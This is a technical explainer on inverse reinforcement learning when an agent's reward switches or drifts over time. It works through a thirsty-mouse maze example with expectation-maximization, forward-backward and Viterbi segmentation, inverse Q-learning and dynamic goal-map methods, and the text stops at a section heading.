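# Inverse reinforcement learning with time-varying or switching reward functions

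## Inferring a reward from behavior, and what a change of goal does to the inference

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. IRL starts with the behavior and infers the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000. Economists had started on nearly the same problem in the 1980s, under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields ended up with much the same equations.

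An inferred reward is useful because it also applies in situations that nobody recorded. If someone blocks a corridor in a maze, a table of which way a mouse turned at each corner is of little use, but a reward that puts a high value on the water spout still implies which detour the mouse will take. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

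Most IRL methods assume that the reward stays the same while the agent acts. This is often harmless for a driver on a single trip, since the destination usually doesn't change. It is a bad assumption for a mouse that enters a maze thirsty, drinks, and then wants to go home. Methods for time-varying and switching rewards are designed for such changes of goal, but understanding how they differ from standard IRL requires understanding standard IRL first.

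### The mouse's decision problem

IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process with five parts. The states are the places in the maze. The actions are what the mouse can do at each place: go left, go right, turn back or stay. The transitions give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action ("Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier). The reward function r(s, a) measures how much the mouse wants to take action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away is multiplied by 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

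A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of the mouse's states and actions. In the simplest setting, the researcher knows every part of the decision process except the reward.

The researcher also needs an assumption about how the mouse turns its wants into choices. If it always took the best action, a single wrong turn would rule out every reward under which that turn was wrong, and real animals and people take wrong turns all the time. IRL therefore usually assumes a Boltzmann policy, under which better actions are exponentially more likely but worse ones still occur. Three formulas define it. The soft Q-function gives the value of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there:

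Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

The soft value of a state combines the values of the actions available in it:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions a

And the policy, the probability of choosing a in s, is:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The word "soft" refers to the second formula. An ordinary Q-function would take the value of the single best action there, and the log of summed exponentials is a smoothed version of that maximum. (Some methods keep the ordinary maximum in the recursion and use the exponential rule only for the final choice.)

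Suppose the mouse stands at a junction with the water one step to the left and home one step to the right. Only the water has a reward, 2.44, and nothing that happens after the mouse arrives counts. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 × 2.44 = 2.2 and going right is worth 0. The soft value of the junction is log(e^2.2 + 1) = 2.3, so the mouse goes left with probability 0.9. If the water were three steps down the left corridor, its reward would have to be about 3.0 to give the same probability.

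Taking the ratio of two choice probabilities makes V cancel, which leaves a relation that matters for everything below:

log [π(left | s) / π(right | s)] = Q(s, left) − Q(s, right)

The left side of the equation is the log-odds of going left, so an observer who knows how often the mouse goes each way at a junction can calculate the difference in value between the two directions. If the mouse goes one way 90 percent of the time, the value of that direction is higher by log 9, or about 2.2.

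There are two ways to understand the randomness in an agent's choices. In the IRL tradition, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for randomizing, which lets the model treat poor actions as random mistakes. In the economic tradition, the agent makes no mistakes, and its choices look random only because it responds to something the observer cannot see. If these unseen influences follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel and are independent at each step, the formulas are exactly the same. A hidden goal is also unseen, but it lasts from one step to the next. A mouse that wanted water a second ago very probably still wants it, and the standard model cannot represent an unseen influence that persists.

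### Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood

Given a candidate reward, the formulas above assign a probability to every action in the recording. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the demonstration under that reward. Researchers work with its logarithm, which is a sum over steps. Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the reward that maximizes this likelihood.

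The name comes from a different derivation, which describes each step by features, such as "at the water spout" or "at home", and totals them over the demonstrations. Many policies would match these totals in expectation. The derivation selects the most random of them, the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes the least beyond what the data require. The weights that enforce the match turn out to act as the weights of a reward function. Gleave and Toyer show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this procedure has the same gradient as maximum likelihood and so leads to the same fit. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also goes from the entropy principle to maximizing the likelihood of the observed data. The likelihood version still makes sense when the reward is a neural network, although the entropy argument no longer justifies it there.

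In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues revised the method as maximum causal entropy IRL, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. The 2008 version also counts randomness in the environment, which makes the modeled agent too willing to gamble when outcomes depend on chance. The two versions agree when the environment is deterministic, as in a maze where going left always takes the mouse left.

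The fitting itself is a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the reward and compute Q and V for it, working backward from the future.
2. Read off the policy and compute how often a mouse following it would visit each place.
3. Compare with the real mouse. If it visited the water spout more often than the policy predicts, raise the reward for water, and if less often, lower it.
4. Repeat until the predicted and observed totals match.

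Step 3 compares totals. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the maze is deterministic, the demonstrations affect the answer only through the discounted sum of their features. Apart from the extra weight that discounting gives early visits, the result is the same whether the mouse alternated between water and home or spent the first half of the night on one and the second half on the other. The fit therefore discards most of the evidence about a change of goal before it estimates the reward.

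A good fit to the training data is weak evidence for a model, especially when that model has several rewards and the one it is compared with has only one. The usual measure is held-out log-likelihood, which is the log of the probability that a model fitted to some of the demonstrations assigns to the actions in the rest. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, fitted their model to 80 percent of the trajectories, tested it on the other 20 percent, and reported the result in bits per decision. On that scale, a perfect prediction scores 0, guessing at random between two directions scores −1, and guessing between four scores −2. The score measures only prediction, so it can't distinguish between the many different rewards that produce identical behavior.

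### What pooling does

Suppose the mouse passes the junction many times, spending equal time under each goal. It goes left with probability 0.9 when it wants water and 0.1 when it wants to go home. The researcher cannot see the goal and fits a single reward to the whole recording.

The overall rate of going left is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The log-odds of a 50 percent choice are zero, so the fitted model assigns both directions the same value, which implies that the mouse is indifferent. The mouse was never indifferent, since its true log-odds of going left were +2.2 for half the time and −2.2 for the other half. Choices at the junction alone also can't show whether a mouse wants water and home equally or wants neither, because both reward functions predict an even split.

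More data makes this worse, if anything. Ten thousand passes pin the rate down more tightly at 0.5, and the researcher becomes very sure of a preference that the mouse never had. An uneven split of time doesn't rescue the estimate either:

| Share of time wanting water | Pooled rate of going left | Inferred log-odds | True log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | +2.2, then −2.2 |
| 75% | 0.70 | +0.85 | +2.2, then −2.2 |
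| 90% | 0.82 | +1.5 | +2.2, then −2.2 |

In the middle row, the researcher would report a mild preference for water. The estimate of 0.85 is lower than the time-weighted average of the two true preferences, 1.1, because the probabilities are averaged before the logarithm is taken.

Fitting a single reward also makes prediction worse. The single-reward model scores −1 bit per decision at this junction, the same as a coin flip. A model given both rewards and the active goal at every pass would score −0.47. The difference, 0.53 bits per decision, is the most that accounting for the change of goal could gain here. Without information about which goal is active, even a model with both rewards correct would predict 50 percent.

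The order of the choices reveals the goal. If the mouse passes the junction twice in a row under the same goal, it goes the same way both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Under the single-reward model, that probability is 0.5. Long runs of lefts followed by long runs of rights are very unlikely for an indifferent mouse but ordinary for one that occasionally changes its goal. Every method for inferring changing rewards uses some form of this pattern.

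In this literature, a "changing reward" is one that changes relative to the states defined in the model, and it often stands in for a variable that nobody measured. The mouse's reward may follow a rule that stays fixed for life, with water worth a lot when the mouse is thirsty and little when it is sated. If the recording included thirst as part of the state, ordinary IRL could handle this rule. Because the recording has only the mouse's position, the reward appears to change.

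The opposite confusion is also possible, because behavior can change while the reward stays fixed. This is most obvious when time is running out. Gleave and Toyer point out that the policy in a finite-horizon problem can depend on the time step. A mouse with ten seconds left in the maze may ignore a distant water spout that it would have run to a minute earlier, even though it wants to drink just as much.

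### Who changes, and when

Researchers have run into the pooling problem in three different situations, and their papers describe them in similar words.

A dataset may combine recordings of agents with different rewards, such as one mouse that always wants water and another that always wants to go home. Ashwood and colleagues list several earlier methods for this case, including one that Monica Babes-Vroman and colleagues published in 2011, and note that these methods did not allow a single agent's reward to vary over time.

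One agent may also have a different reward on different occasions, so that the mouse goes out for water on one run and heads straight home on the next. A method that sorts whole demonstrations into groups works here too, because it can be applied whether or not the demonstrations came from the same animal. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) describes the 2011 method as one that clusters entire trajectories by intention and does not allow a switch inside a trajectory.

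The remaining possibility is that one agent's reward changes within a demonstration, as when the mouse sets out for water and partway through the recording heads home. This case is the subject from here on, and it is much harder than when the reward is fixed within each run. A fixed reward can change only between recordings, so each run needs just one label. If the mouse can change its goal at any moment, the researcher has to label every step. With two goals, a run of 50 steps has 2^50 possible labelings, about a million billion, and the researcher must infer the rewards at the same time as the labels.

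If an experimenter cut the recording at exactly the moments when the goal changed, each segment would have a single fixed reward, which is easier to infer, but most of the difficulty is in knowing where to cut.

### Two ways to let the reward change

Giving the mouse a separate reward function at every time step does not solve the problem, because the data cannot determine that many rewards. In a maze with 127 places, a run of 500 steps would require estimating 63,500 numbers. A single demonstration provides only one action per step, and the researcher can always explain that action by a reward that favored exactly that action at that step. The resulting model fits everything the mouse did but gives no basis for predicting what it will do next.

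So the reward has to be free to change, but only within limits. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes assuming either that the reward changes as few times as possible or that the rewards at all time steps share a small set of features. The methods researchers have applied to animals make similar assumptions and fall into two families.

A switching reward jumps between a small number of fixed reward functions. A hidden label, called the mode, marks which one is active at each step. Researchers usually fit switching rewards by expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the modes and refitting the reward functions. A drifting reward changes gradually from step to step. For example, the mouse's reward for reaching water falls as its reward for returning home rises, and for a while both motivate it.

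## Splitting a demonstration into segments with different rewards

Methods for switching rewards grew out of the simpler task of sorting whole demonstrations by the reward behind them. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) considered a set of driving recordings that aren't labeled by purpose. The driver might be trying to reach the store safely one day and rushing to a meeting on another. They called each purpose an intention and gave it its own reward function.

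### One label per demonstration

The problem is circular. Given the labels, a researcher could fit a reward to each group of recordings by ordinary IRL. Given the rewards, the researcher could work out the labels by checking which reward makes each recording most probable. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a random guess at the rewards and alternates between these two calculations:

- **E-step:** For every demonstration, compute the probability that it belongs to each group. This is proportional to the group's share of the data times the probability that the group's policy assigns to the demonstrated actions.
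- **M-step:** Set each group's share to the average of these probabilities. Then refit each group's reward by maximum likelihood, weighting every demonstration by its probability of belonging to that group.

A demonstration that belongs to one group with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3 counts toward both rewards, with those weights.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried this on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles between the start and the goal, using twelve demonstrations from two experts, one who avoided the puddles and one who ignored them. They allowed the algorithm five groups, but it produced only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies of these. It sorted the clear-cut demonstrations correctly and split the ambiguous ones between groups. In a second test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, ranging from careful driving to hitting every other car on purpose.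 Grouping these recordings first produced a policy that matched a new drive better than policies learned from all the recordings pooled together or from the new drive alone.

None of this helps when the goal changes during a recording. Take the junction from before, where the mouse goes left with probability 0.9 when it wants water and 0.1 when it wants to go home. Suppose it goes left 12 times, then loses interest in water and goes right 8 times. Each left multiplies the odds of the label "water" by nine, and each right divides them by nine. If the odds start even, they end at 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favor of "water", so the algorithm assigns a probability of over 0.999 to the mouse having wanted water the whole time.

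The M-step then treats the eight homeward choices as evidence about the reward for water. If every run in the water group looked like this one, the fitted rate of going left would be 0.6 and the inferred log-odds would be 0.4, while the true log-odds under thirst are 2.2. With ten lefts and ten rights, the algorithm would report a 50 percent chance that the mouse wanted water throughout and a 50 percent chance that it wanted to go home throughout, but both hypotheses are false. Adding a third group for mixed runs doesn't fix this, because the algorithm would still fit a single reward to choices made under different goals.

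### A label for every step

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, assigned a reward label to each step instead of giving the whole demonstration one label. The title refers to an open question from the early IRL papers about whether behavior that fits no single reward might still fit a different reward in each region of the state space. Their example is a driver who sets off for lunch by the highway and changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect.

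Their model is a probabilistic graphical model, which is a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others. For the mouse, each step works like this:

1. The mouse arrives at a place, still in the mode it had at the previous step.
2. The mode either stays the same or changes, with probabilities that depend on the old mode and on the place. This is the mode transition rule.
3. The mouse chooses an action from the Boltzmann policy for the mode it is now in.
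4. The action takes the mouse to its next place. The mode affects this only through the action.

The researcher can see the places and actions but not the modes. The algorithm takes the number of reward functions and the probabilities in item 4 as given, and estimates everything else.

The model computes each mode's policy in advance, as if that mode's reward would last forever. A simulated mouse in the "home" mode therefore never detours past the water in anticipation of later thirst. Nguyen and colleagues defend this by arguing that the triggers for a switch, such as a toll or a traffic jam, are often visible only on arrival, so the agent could not have planned around them.

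They offer two versions of the mode transition rule. In the first, every place has its own table of switching probabilities. With two modes and a maze of 127 places, there are 254 probabilities to estimate, and the data provide no estimate for a place the mouse never visited. The second version computes the switching probability from a weighted sum of features that the researcher can observe at each place, such as whether there is a barrier. All places share the same weights, so with two modes and two features the algorithm estimates only four weights. These give a switching probability for any place whose features are known, even if the mouse never visited it.

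In one simulation, an agent heading for a destination may turn back when it meets a barrier. The probability that it keeps its goal is the logistic function of a sum, which has a constant term of 12 and an added term of −11 at a barrier. At a barrier, the sum is 1, so the agent keeps its goal with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731 and turns back with probability 0.269. Elsewhere the sum is 12, and the probability of turning back is about 6 in a million.

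### One E-step, worked through

The E-step must now compute the probability of each mode at every time step, given the whole demonstration. Listing every possible sequence of modes is infeasible for long demonstrations. The forward-backward algorithm, which dates back to work on hidden Markov chains in the 1960s, computes the same probabilities in two passes through the data.

Suppose a demonstration has three steps and two possible goals, A and B. Under the current reward estimates, the three observed actions have probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 if the goal is A, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if it is B. Both goals are equally likely at the start, and the chance of keeping the same goal from one step to the next is 0.9 everywhere.

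The forward sweep computes a number α for each mode at each step, which is the probability of all the actions so far together with being in that mode now:

α₁(A) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and α₁(B) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

α₂(A) = (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.185, and α₂(B) = (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 0.5 = 0.065

α₃(A) = (0.185 × 0.9 + 0.065 × 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.0173, and α₃(B) = (0.185 × 0.1 + 0.065 × 0.9) × 0.7 = 0.0539

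Each bracket adds the probabilities of arriving in a mode by staying in it or by switching to it, and the last factor is the probability of the observed action under that mode.

The backward sweep computes a number β, which is the probability of all the later actions given the mode now. No actions follow the last step, so β₃ is 1 for both modes. Working backward:

β₂(A) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16, and β₂(B) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.64

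β₁(A) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.104, and β₁(B) = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.296

The posterior probability of a mode is its product α × β divided by the sum of these products over both modes. At the first step, the posterior for A is 0.4 × 0.104 / (0.4 × 0.104 + 0.1 × 0.296) = 0.58.

| Probability of goal A | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging each step alone | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
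| Using the step and everything before it | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Using the whole demonstration | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The rows differ because modes tend to persist, so each action is also evidence about the modes at neighboring steps. The second action is equally likely under both goals, so on its own it gives no information about the mode. The first action favors A by 4 to 1, and the forward sweep uses it to give A a probability of 0.74 at the second step. The third action favors B by 7 to 1, and the backward sweep applies this evidence to the earlier steps, lowering the probability of A from 0.74 to 0.42 at the second step and from 0.80 to 0.58 at the first. At the third step, the earlier evidence for A raises its posterior probability from 0.125 to 0.24.

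If the chance of staying were 0.5, the mode at one step would carry no information about the next, and the bottom row would equal the top one. If it were 1, all three steps would share a label, and the method would reduce to the whole-demonstration clustering of 2011. According to Sheng and colleagues, the computation required for the two sweeps grows with the number of steps times the square of the number of modes, so doubling the length of a recording doubles the computation.

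The M-step uses these posteriors as weights. The first action counts as 0.58 of an observation when the algorithm refits the reward for A, and as 0.42 when it refits the reward for B. The same sweeps give the expected number of switches, from which the M-step re-estimates the transition probabilities. In the example, the estimated chance of staying in A falls from 0.90 to 0.64, and the chance of staying in B rises to 0.98. Three steps are far too few to justify changes this large, but a real dataset would add up the expected counts over thousands of steps.

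In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the refitting splits into separate problems for the starting probabilities, each reward function and the mode transition rule. The algorithm finds the rewards by gradient ascent, which makes small changes to the weights that raise the likelihood. This is the slow part, because every change to a reward means solving the agent's decision problem again.

### The most likely partition

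After EM has finished, a researcher usually wants a single estimate of where the goal changed. Nguyen and colleagues use the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of modes. It works like the forward sweep, but keeps only the most probable path to each mode instead of summing the probabilities of all paths.

In the worked example, the result may come as a surprise:

| Labeling of the three steps | Probability given the data |
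| --- | --- |
| B, B, B | 0.40 |
| A, A, A | 0.23 |
| A, A, B | 0.18 |
| A, B, B | 0.18 |
| The other four together | 0.02 |

Viterbi labels all three steps B, although the posterior for A at the first step is 0.58. Both results are correct. Three of the four likely labelings begin with A, but each is less probable than the fourth, which begins with B. The partition also contains no switch, even though the probability that the goal changed at least once is 37 percent. Publishing only the partition hides this uncertainty. The partition is most likely to omit short segments, because every visit to another mode requires two improbable switches.

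### Tests on simulated agents, and the reviewers' doubts

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method in two 5 × 5 grid worlds, where moves succeeded with probability 0.85. In one, the agent always headed for the same destination but had two reward functions, one favoring travel over land and the other through water. It could switch between them at only two cells, with probability 0.5 in one direction and 0.7 in the other, and the algorithm had to learn separate switching probabilities for each cell. In the other world, the agent sometimes turned back at barriers, and the algorithm was given the barriers' locations.

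In both worlds, the new method assigned clearly higher probability to the demonstrations than whole-demonstration clustering did, and with enough data it came close to the score of the true model. In the barrier world, the researchers also tested the method on unvisited states by deleting every demonstration that passed through one of the barrier cells. The estimated mode transition rule at that cell was still very close to the true one. However, the simulated agent's switching followed the same kind of formula that the algorithm was fitting, so this test shows that the method can recover a rule of that form, but not that it would work for animals or people whose switching follows some other rule.

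The score was also lenient. It averaged the log-likelihood over all demonstrations in the dataset, including those used for fitting, so it was not a proper held-out test. Nguyen and colleagues also found that some switching probabilities in the land-and-water world were badly estimated, but that this hardly affected the score, because few demonstrations were informative about them. These probabilities still matter to a researcher who wants to know when the goal changes.

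In the published reviews of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, one reviewer's main complaint was that the grid worlds described each cell with so few features that any single reward was bound to do badly. The authors conceded in their published reply that more features would let one reward explain everything in some cases, and said that their method was for the other cases. The land-and-water world is at least partly one of those, because the agent there acts differently at the same cell depending on its mode, and no fixed reward can predict that. But a reward with a separate value for every cell would have been a stronger baseline, and nobody ran that comparison.

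The same reviewer asked for a different measure, which was how well an agent following the inferred reward would do under the true one. Nguyen and colleagues replied that the true rewards are often unavailable in real data. That is fair for real recordings, but they wrote the grid-world rewards themselves and could have reported the measure there.

Reviewers also objected that the method needs to know in advance how many reward functions there are and how the environment responds to actions. The reply was that one could learn the environment's responses by counting what followed each action, and that choosing the number of reward functions was left to future work. That choice remains a separate, hard problem.

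### A simpler chain and rewards from linear equations

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) kept the overall plan but replaced two of its parts. They call their algorithm hierarchical inverse Q-learning.

Their mode transition rule is a single table of probabilities, as in the worked example. Modes form a Markov chain, so the chance of switching depends only on the current mode, not on where the mouse is, how long it has been in that mode, or how much it has drunk. If the chance of staying is 0.9, a mode lasts ten steps on average, and a mouse that has wanted water for fifty steps is no more likely to give up at the next step than one that has just started wanting it. This is a crude picture of thirst, and later methods let the rule depend on place and history. But two modes need only two switching probabilities,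 and a modest dataset is enough to estimate them well.

The other replacement removes the slow search for the rewards. It comes from Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, who noticed that a Boltzmann policy makes the reward a solution of linear equations. If the values of the later states are already known, rearranging the policy formula gives:

r(s, a) = μ(s, a) + c(s), where μ(s, a) = log π(a | s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

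Here c(s) is the same for all actions in state s, π(a | s) is how often the agent took action a there, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Kalweit and colleagues call the ordinary maximum an approximation, because it treats the agent as randomizing at each step without expecting to randomize later.

Writing each action's reward in terms of the rewards of the other actions in the same state eliminates the unknown c(s). This gives one linear equation per action, and the algorithm solves the equations by least squares. In a task with a definite end, it starts from the final states and works backward, visiting each state once. In a task without an end, it repeats the calculation until the values converge. On the simulated Objectworld benchmark, it was up to several orders of magnitude faster than maximum entropy IRL.

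Suppose the mouse goes left 90 percent of the time and right 10 percent, and nothing that happens afterward counts. Then μ is log 0.9 ≈ −0.1 for left and log 0.1 ≈ −2.3 for right. The equations determine only that the reward for going left is higher by 2.2, so rewards of 2.2 and 0 satisfy them, as do 0 and −2.2. A standard least-squares solver returns the smallest solution, which is +1.1 and −1.1. Kalweit and colleagues write that their method can recover the true reward from enough samples, but this is too strong, because one constant per state remains free and the solver sets it by convention.

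These rewards do not constrain the segmentation. When every state and action has its own reward, Kalweit and colleagues' solution reproduces the observed action frequencies exactly, whatever they are. Each mode can therefore have any policy that gives every action some probability, and the algorithm would find the same segments if it fitted a table of action probabilities for each mode without using rewards. Nguyen and colleagues' rewards do constrain the segmentation, because they are weighted sums of a few features, and a mode that seeks the destination must seek it from every cell. Their rewards can also provide information about cells that the agent never visited in that mode, while hierarchical inverse Q-learning needs separate data for each mode at every place.

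Zhu and colleagues combine the closed-form solution with EM by sampling steps according to their posteriors. For each mode, the algorithm includes each step with probability equal to its posterior for that mode, then solves for the reward on the resulting subset. In the worked example, the first step would enter the data for A with probability 0.58. Because the draws for A and B are separate, a step can be in both subsets or in neither.

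Another version works when the probabilities of the next state are unknown. It keeps a running estimate, called a shifted Q-function, of the value that follows an action, excluding the immediate reward. Each time the recording shows the agent taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the algorithm moves this estimate slightly toward γ times the highest Q-value at s′. Over many transitions, each outcome contributes as often as it occurs, so averaging over the recording replaces the probabilities. The algorithm then uses the estimate in the same linear relation to update the reward. These updates provide no information about the consequences of actions the agent never took.

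Zhu and colleagues say Nguyen's method is restricted to "linearly-solvable" environments, a class of decision problems that are easy to solve. This appears to be a mistake, because Nguyen and colleagues solve ordinary decision problems by iteration and list the linearly solvable kind as future work.

### Where the algorithm breaks

EM improves the fit from its starting point, but it can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby and still far from the best. In the simplest example, both modes start with identical rewards and the same chance of staying. Every posterior is then 0.5, so both rewards get the same weighted data and come out identical again. The algorithm never leaves the pooled single-reward solution, although a much better solution with two rewards exists.

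Random starting points avoid that trap, and the usual remedy for the others is to try many starting points. Nguyen and colleagues ran EM from 20 random starts and kept the run with the best value of EM's own objective. Zhu and colleagues ran 10 and kept the one that scored best on the test set. This is a real weakness in their evaluation, because using the test set to choose a model makes the reported scores look somewhat better than they should. For sorting whole demonstrations, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, proposed a less random start, in which a quick clustering of the demonstrations by their features supplies the initial groups. This is harder to do when the goal changes within a demonstration, since there are no ready-made pieces to cluster.

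The labels are arbitrary, because swapping A and B throughout, along with their rewards and switching probabilities, gives exactly the same likelihood. Three modes have six equivalent solutions, and five have 120. This doesn't matter within one fit, but it complicates comparisons between fits, because mode 1 in one mouse may correspond to mode 3 in another. Zhu and colleagues handle this by first fitting all the animals together, then starting each animal's own fit from the shared result. A person later chooses names such as "thirsty" based on what the fitted behavior resembles.

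The most basic difficulty is that some steps look the same under both goals. In *Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Intention, Unlabeled, and Overlapping Demonstrations*, Bighashdel and colleagues (2023) call a state and action that occur under more than one intention a shared pair. They use "separability" for how easily the intentions can be distinguished using such pairs overall. They varied separability in a synthetic driving task and also tested four simulated robot tasks. Existing methods failed to learn the underlying rewards when demonstrations overlapped, and the advantage of their own clustering method grew as separability fell. A better algorithm can extract more information from the steps that differ, but if both goals lead to the same action with the same probability everywhere the agent goes, the demonstration contains no information that could separate them.

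Steps that are equally likely under both goals also make the time of a switch uncertain. In the worked example, the second action is such a step, and the labelings "A, A, B" and "A, B, B" have the same probability. Suppose that the mouse makes one choice that only a thirsty mouse would make, walks nine steps down a corridor that leads to both the water and home, and then makes a choice that only a mouse heading home would make. If it switched goals once, and both goals are equally persistent, all ten possible times for the switch are equally probable. The posterior probability of "water" therefore falls by 0.1 at every step along the corridor. A plot of it looks like a gradual loss of interest in water, even though the goal in the model changed all at once.

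## Rewards that drift smoothly

A posterior can fall gradually even when the goal changed all at once, but goals can also change gradually, as thirst probably does when a mouse drinks a little at a time. A switching reward describes this badly because exactly one mode is active at each step. It can approximate fading thirst only with extra modes such as "very thirsty" and "slightly thirsty", each with its own reward to estimate.

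Ashwood and colleagues designed dynamic inverse reinforcement learning for rewards that change gradually. They wanted to model mice in a maze, and they expected the animals' thirst, hunger and fatigue to vary slowly compared with the pace of individual decisions.

### Goal maps and their weights

The method builds the reward out of a few goal maps. Each goal map is one fixed assignment of reward to every state. A "water" map might give 1 to the water spout and 0 to everywhere else, and a "home" map might do the same for home. The reward at time t is a weighted sum of the maps:

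r_t(s) = w₁(t) · g₁(s) + w₂(t) · g₂(s) + …

Here g₁(s) is the fixed reward that the first map gives to state s, and w₁(t) is the map's weight, which changes with time t.

At the junction with water one step to the left and home one step to the right, the log-odds of going left are 0.9 times the difference between the two weights. If the water weight falls steadily from 2.44 to 0 while the home weight rises from 0 to 2.44, the mouse's choices change like this:

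| Water weight | Home weight | Log-odds of left | Probability of left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.44 | 0 | +2.2 | 0.90 |
| 1.83 | 0.61 | +1.1 | 0.75 |
| 1.22 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.61 | 1.83 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 2.44 | −2.2 | 0.10 |

In the middle row, the mouse chooses each option 50 percent of the time because it wants both equally. Earlier, a researcher also got 50 percent, but by pooling the choices of a mouse that wanted only one of them at any given time.

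The weights also determine how consistently the mouse chooses. With a water weight of 0.244 and a home weight of 0, it would go left only 55 percent of the time. Because the model has no separate setting for how carefully the mouse chooses, a mouse that becomes careless looks the same as one that has lost interest in the rewards.

### The random-walk prior

To keep the weights from changing arbitrarily, Ashwood and colleagues assume that each one follows a random walk:

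w_k(t) = w_k(t − 1) + noise, where the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

During fitting, this penalizes changes in the weights. Changing a weight by d in a single step lowers the log-probability by d²/(2σ²). In their simulation, σ was 2^−3.5, or about 0.09, so a change of 1 lowers the log-probability by 64 if it happens in one step, but by only 6.4 if it is spread evenly over ten. Making one choice at the junction nine times as probable raises the log-probability by 2.2, so it would take about 29 such choices to offset the sudden change. A smaller σ makes the fitted curve smoother, and a very large σ leaves the weights free to jump.

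The maps and weights take far fewer parameters than a separate reward at every time step. With S states, T time steps and K maps, the count falls from S × T to (S + T) × K. In the maze, with 127 places, 500 steps and two maps, it falls from 63,500 to 1,254. A third map would add 627. The random walk reduces the effective number of parameters further, because weights at neighboring time steps can't differ by much.

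### Fitting the maps and weights in turn

If the weights were known, fitting the maps would be an ordinary IRL problem, and if the maps were known, only the weights would be left. So the algorithm alternates:

1. Start with random maps and random weights.
2. Hold the weights fixed. Compute the reward and policy at every time step, then adjust the maps by gradient ascent to make the recorded actions more probable. A penalty on the squared entries of the maps keeps them small.
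3. Hold the maps fixed and adjust the weights in the same way, with the random-walk penalty.
4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

As in Nguyen and colleagues' method, the algorithm computes each policy as if the reward at that moment would last forever.

The algorithm resembles expectation-maximization, but it has no hidden labels to average over and returns one best estimate of each weight. Ashwood and colleagues put 95 percent confidence intervals around the weights, based on how sharply the fit worsens when a weight moves away from its estimate. They hold the maps fixed when computing these intervals, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about the maps.

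The researchers choose the number of maps, the strength of the penalty on them, the discount factor, and σ by trying many values and keeping those that best predict held-out trajectories. Fitting about 4,000 decisions in the 127-place maze took 20 minutes on a laptop.

### What the simulation recovered

Ashwood and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid where an agent could move in four directions or stay. They defined two goal maps, one rewarding only a home cell in the corner and the other only a water cell at the bottom. They drew the maps' weights for 50 time steps from the random walk. Water was the most rewarding cell for about the first 25 steps, and home was the most rewarding at the end. They generated 200 trajectories from these rewards and fitted the model to most of them.

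The recovered maps, weights and total rewards closely matched the true ones. Models with two and three maps predicted the held-out trajectories equally well, and the researchers examined the two-map model because there were two true maps. They also report a successful recovery in a simulated maze with 127 places.

Before making the comparison, they had to remove some ambiguities. Adding the same constant to every state's reward at one time step changes no choices, so the data can't determine that constant. Doubling a map and halving its weights leaves the rewards unchanged.

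Using more than one map also makes the interpretation ambiguous. Instead of a water map and a home map, the model could use their sum and their difference. The weight on the sum would then measure how much the mouse wants either thing, and the weight on the difference would measure how far it prefers water. The total reward would be the same at every step, and with suitable scaling, so would both penalties. If a researcher finds one map that peaks at the water and another that peaks at home, the pair is a convenient description of the reward, but the mouse's choices alone don't favor it over the alternatives.

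The simulation was also favorable to the algorithm, because the data came from the same kind of random walk that the algorithm assumes and all 200 trajectories followed the same time course. For example, water was the best cell in every trajectory for the first 25 steps.

### One time course for many runs

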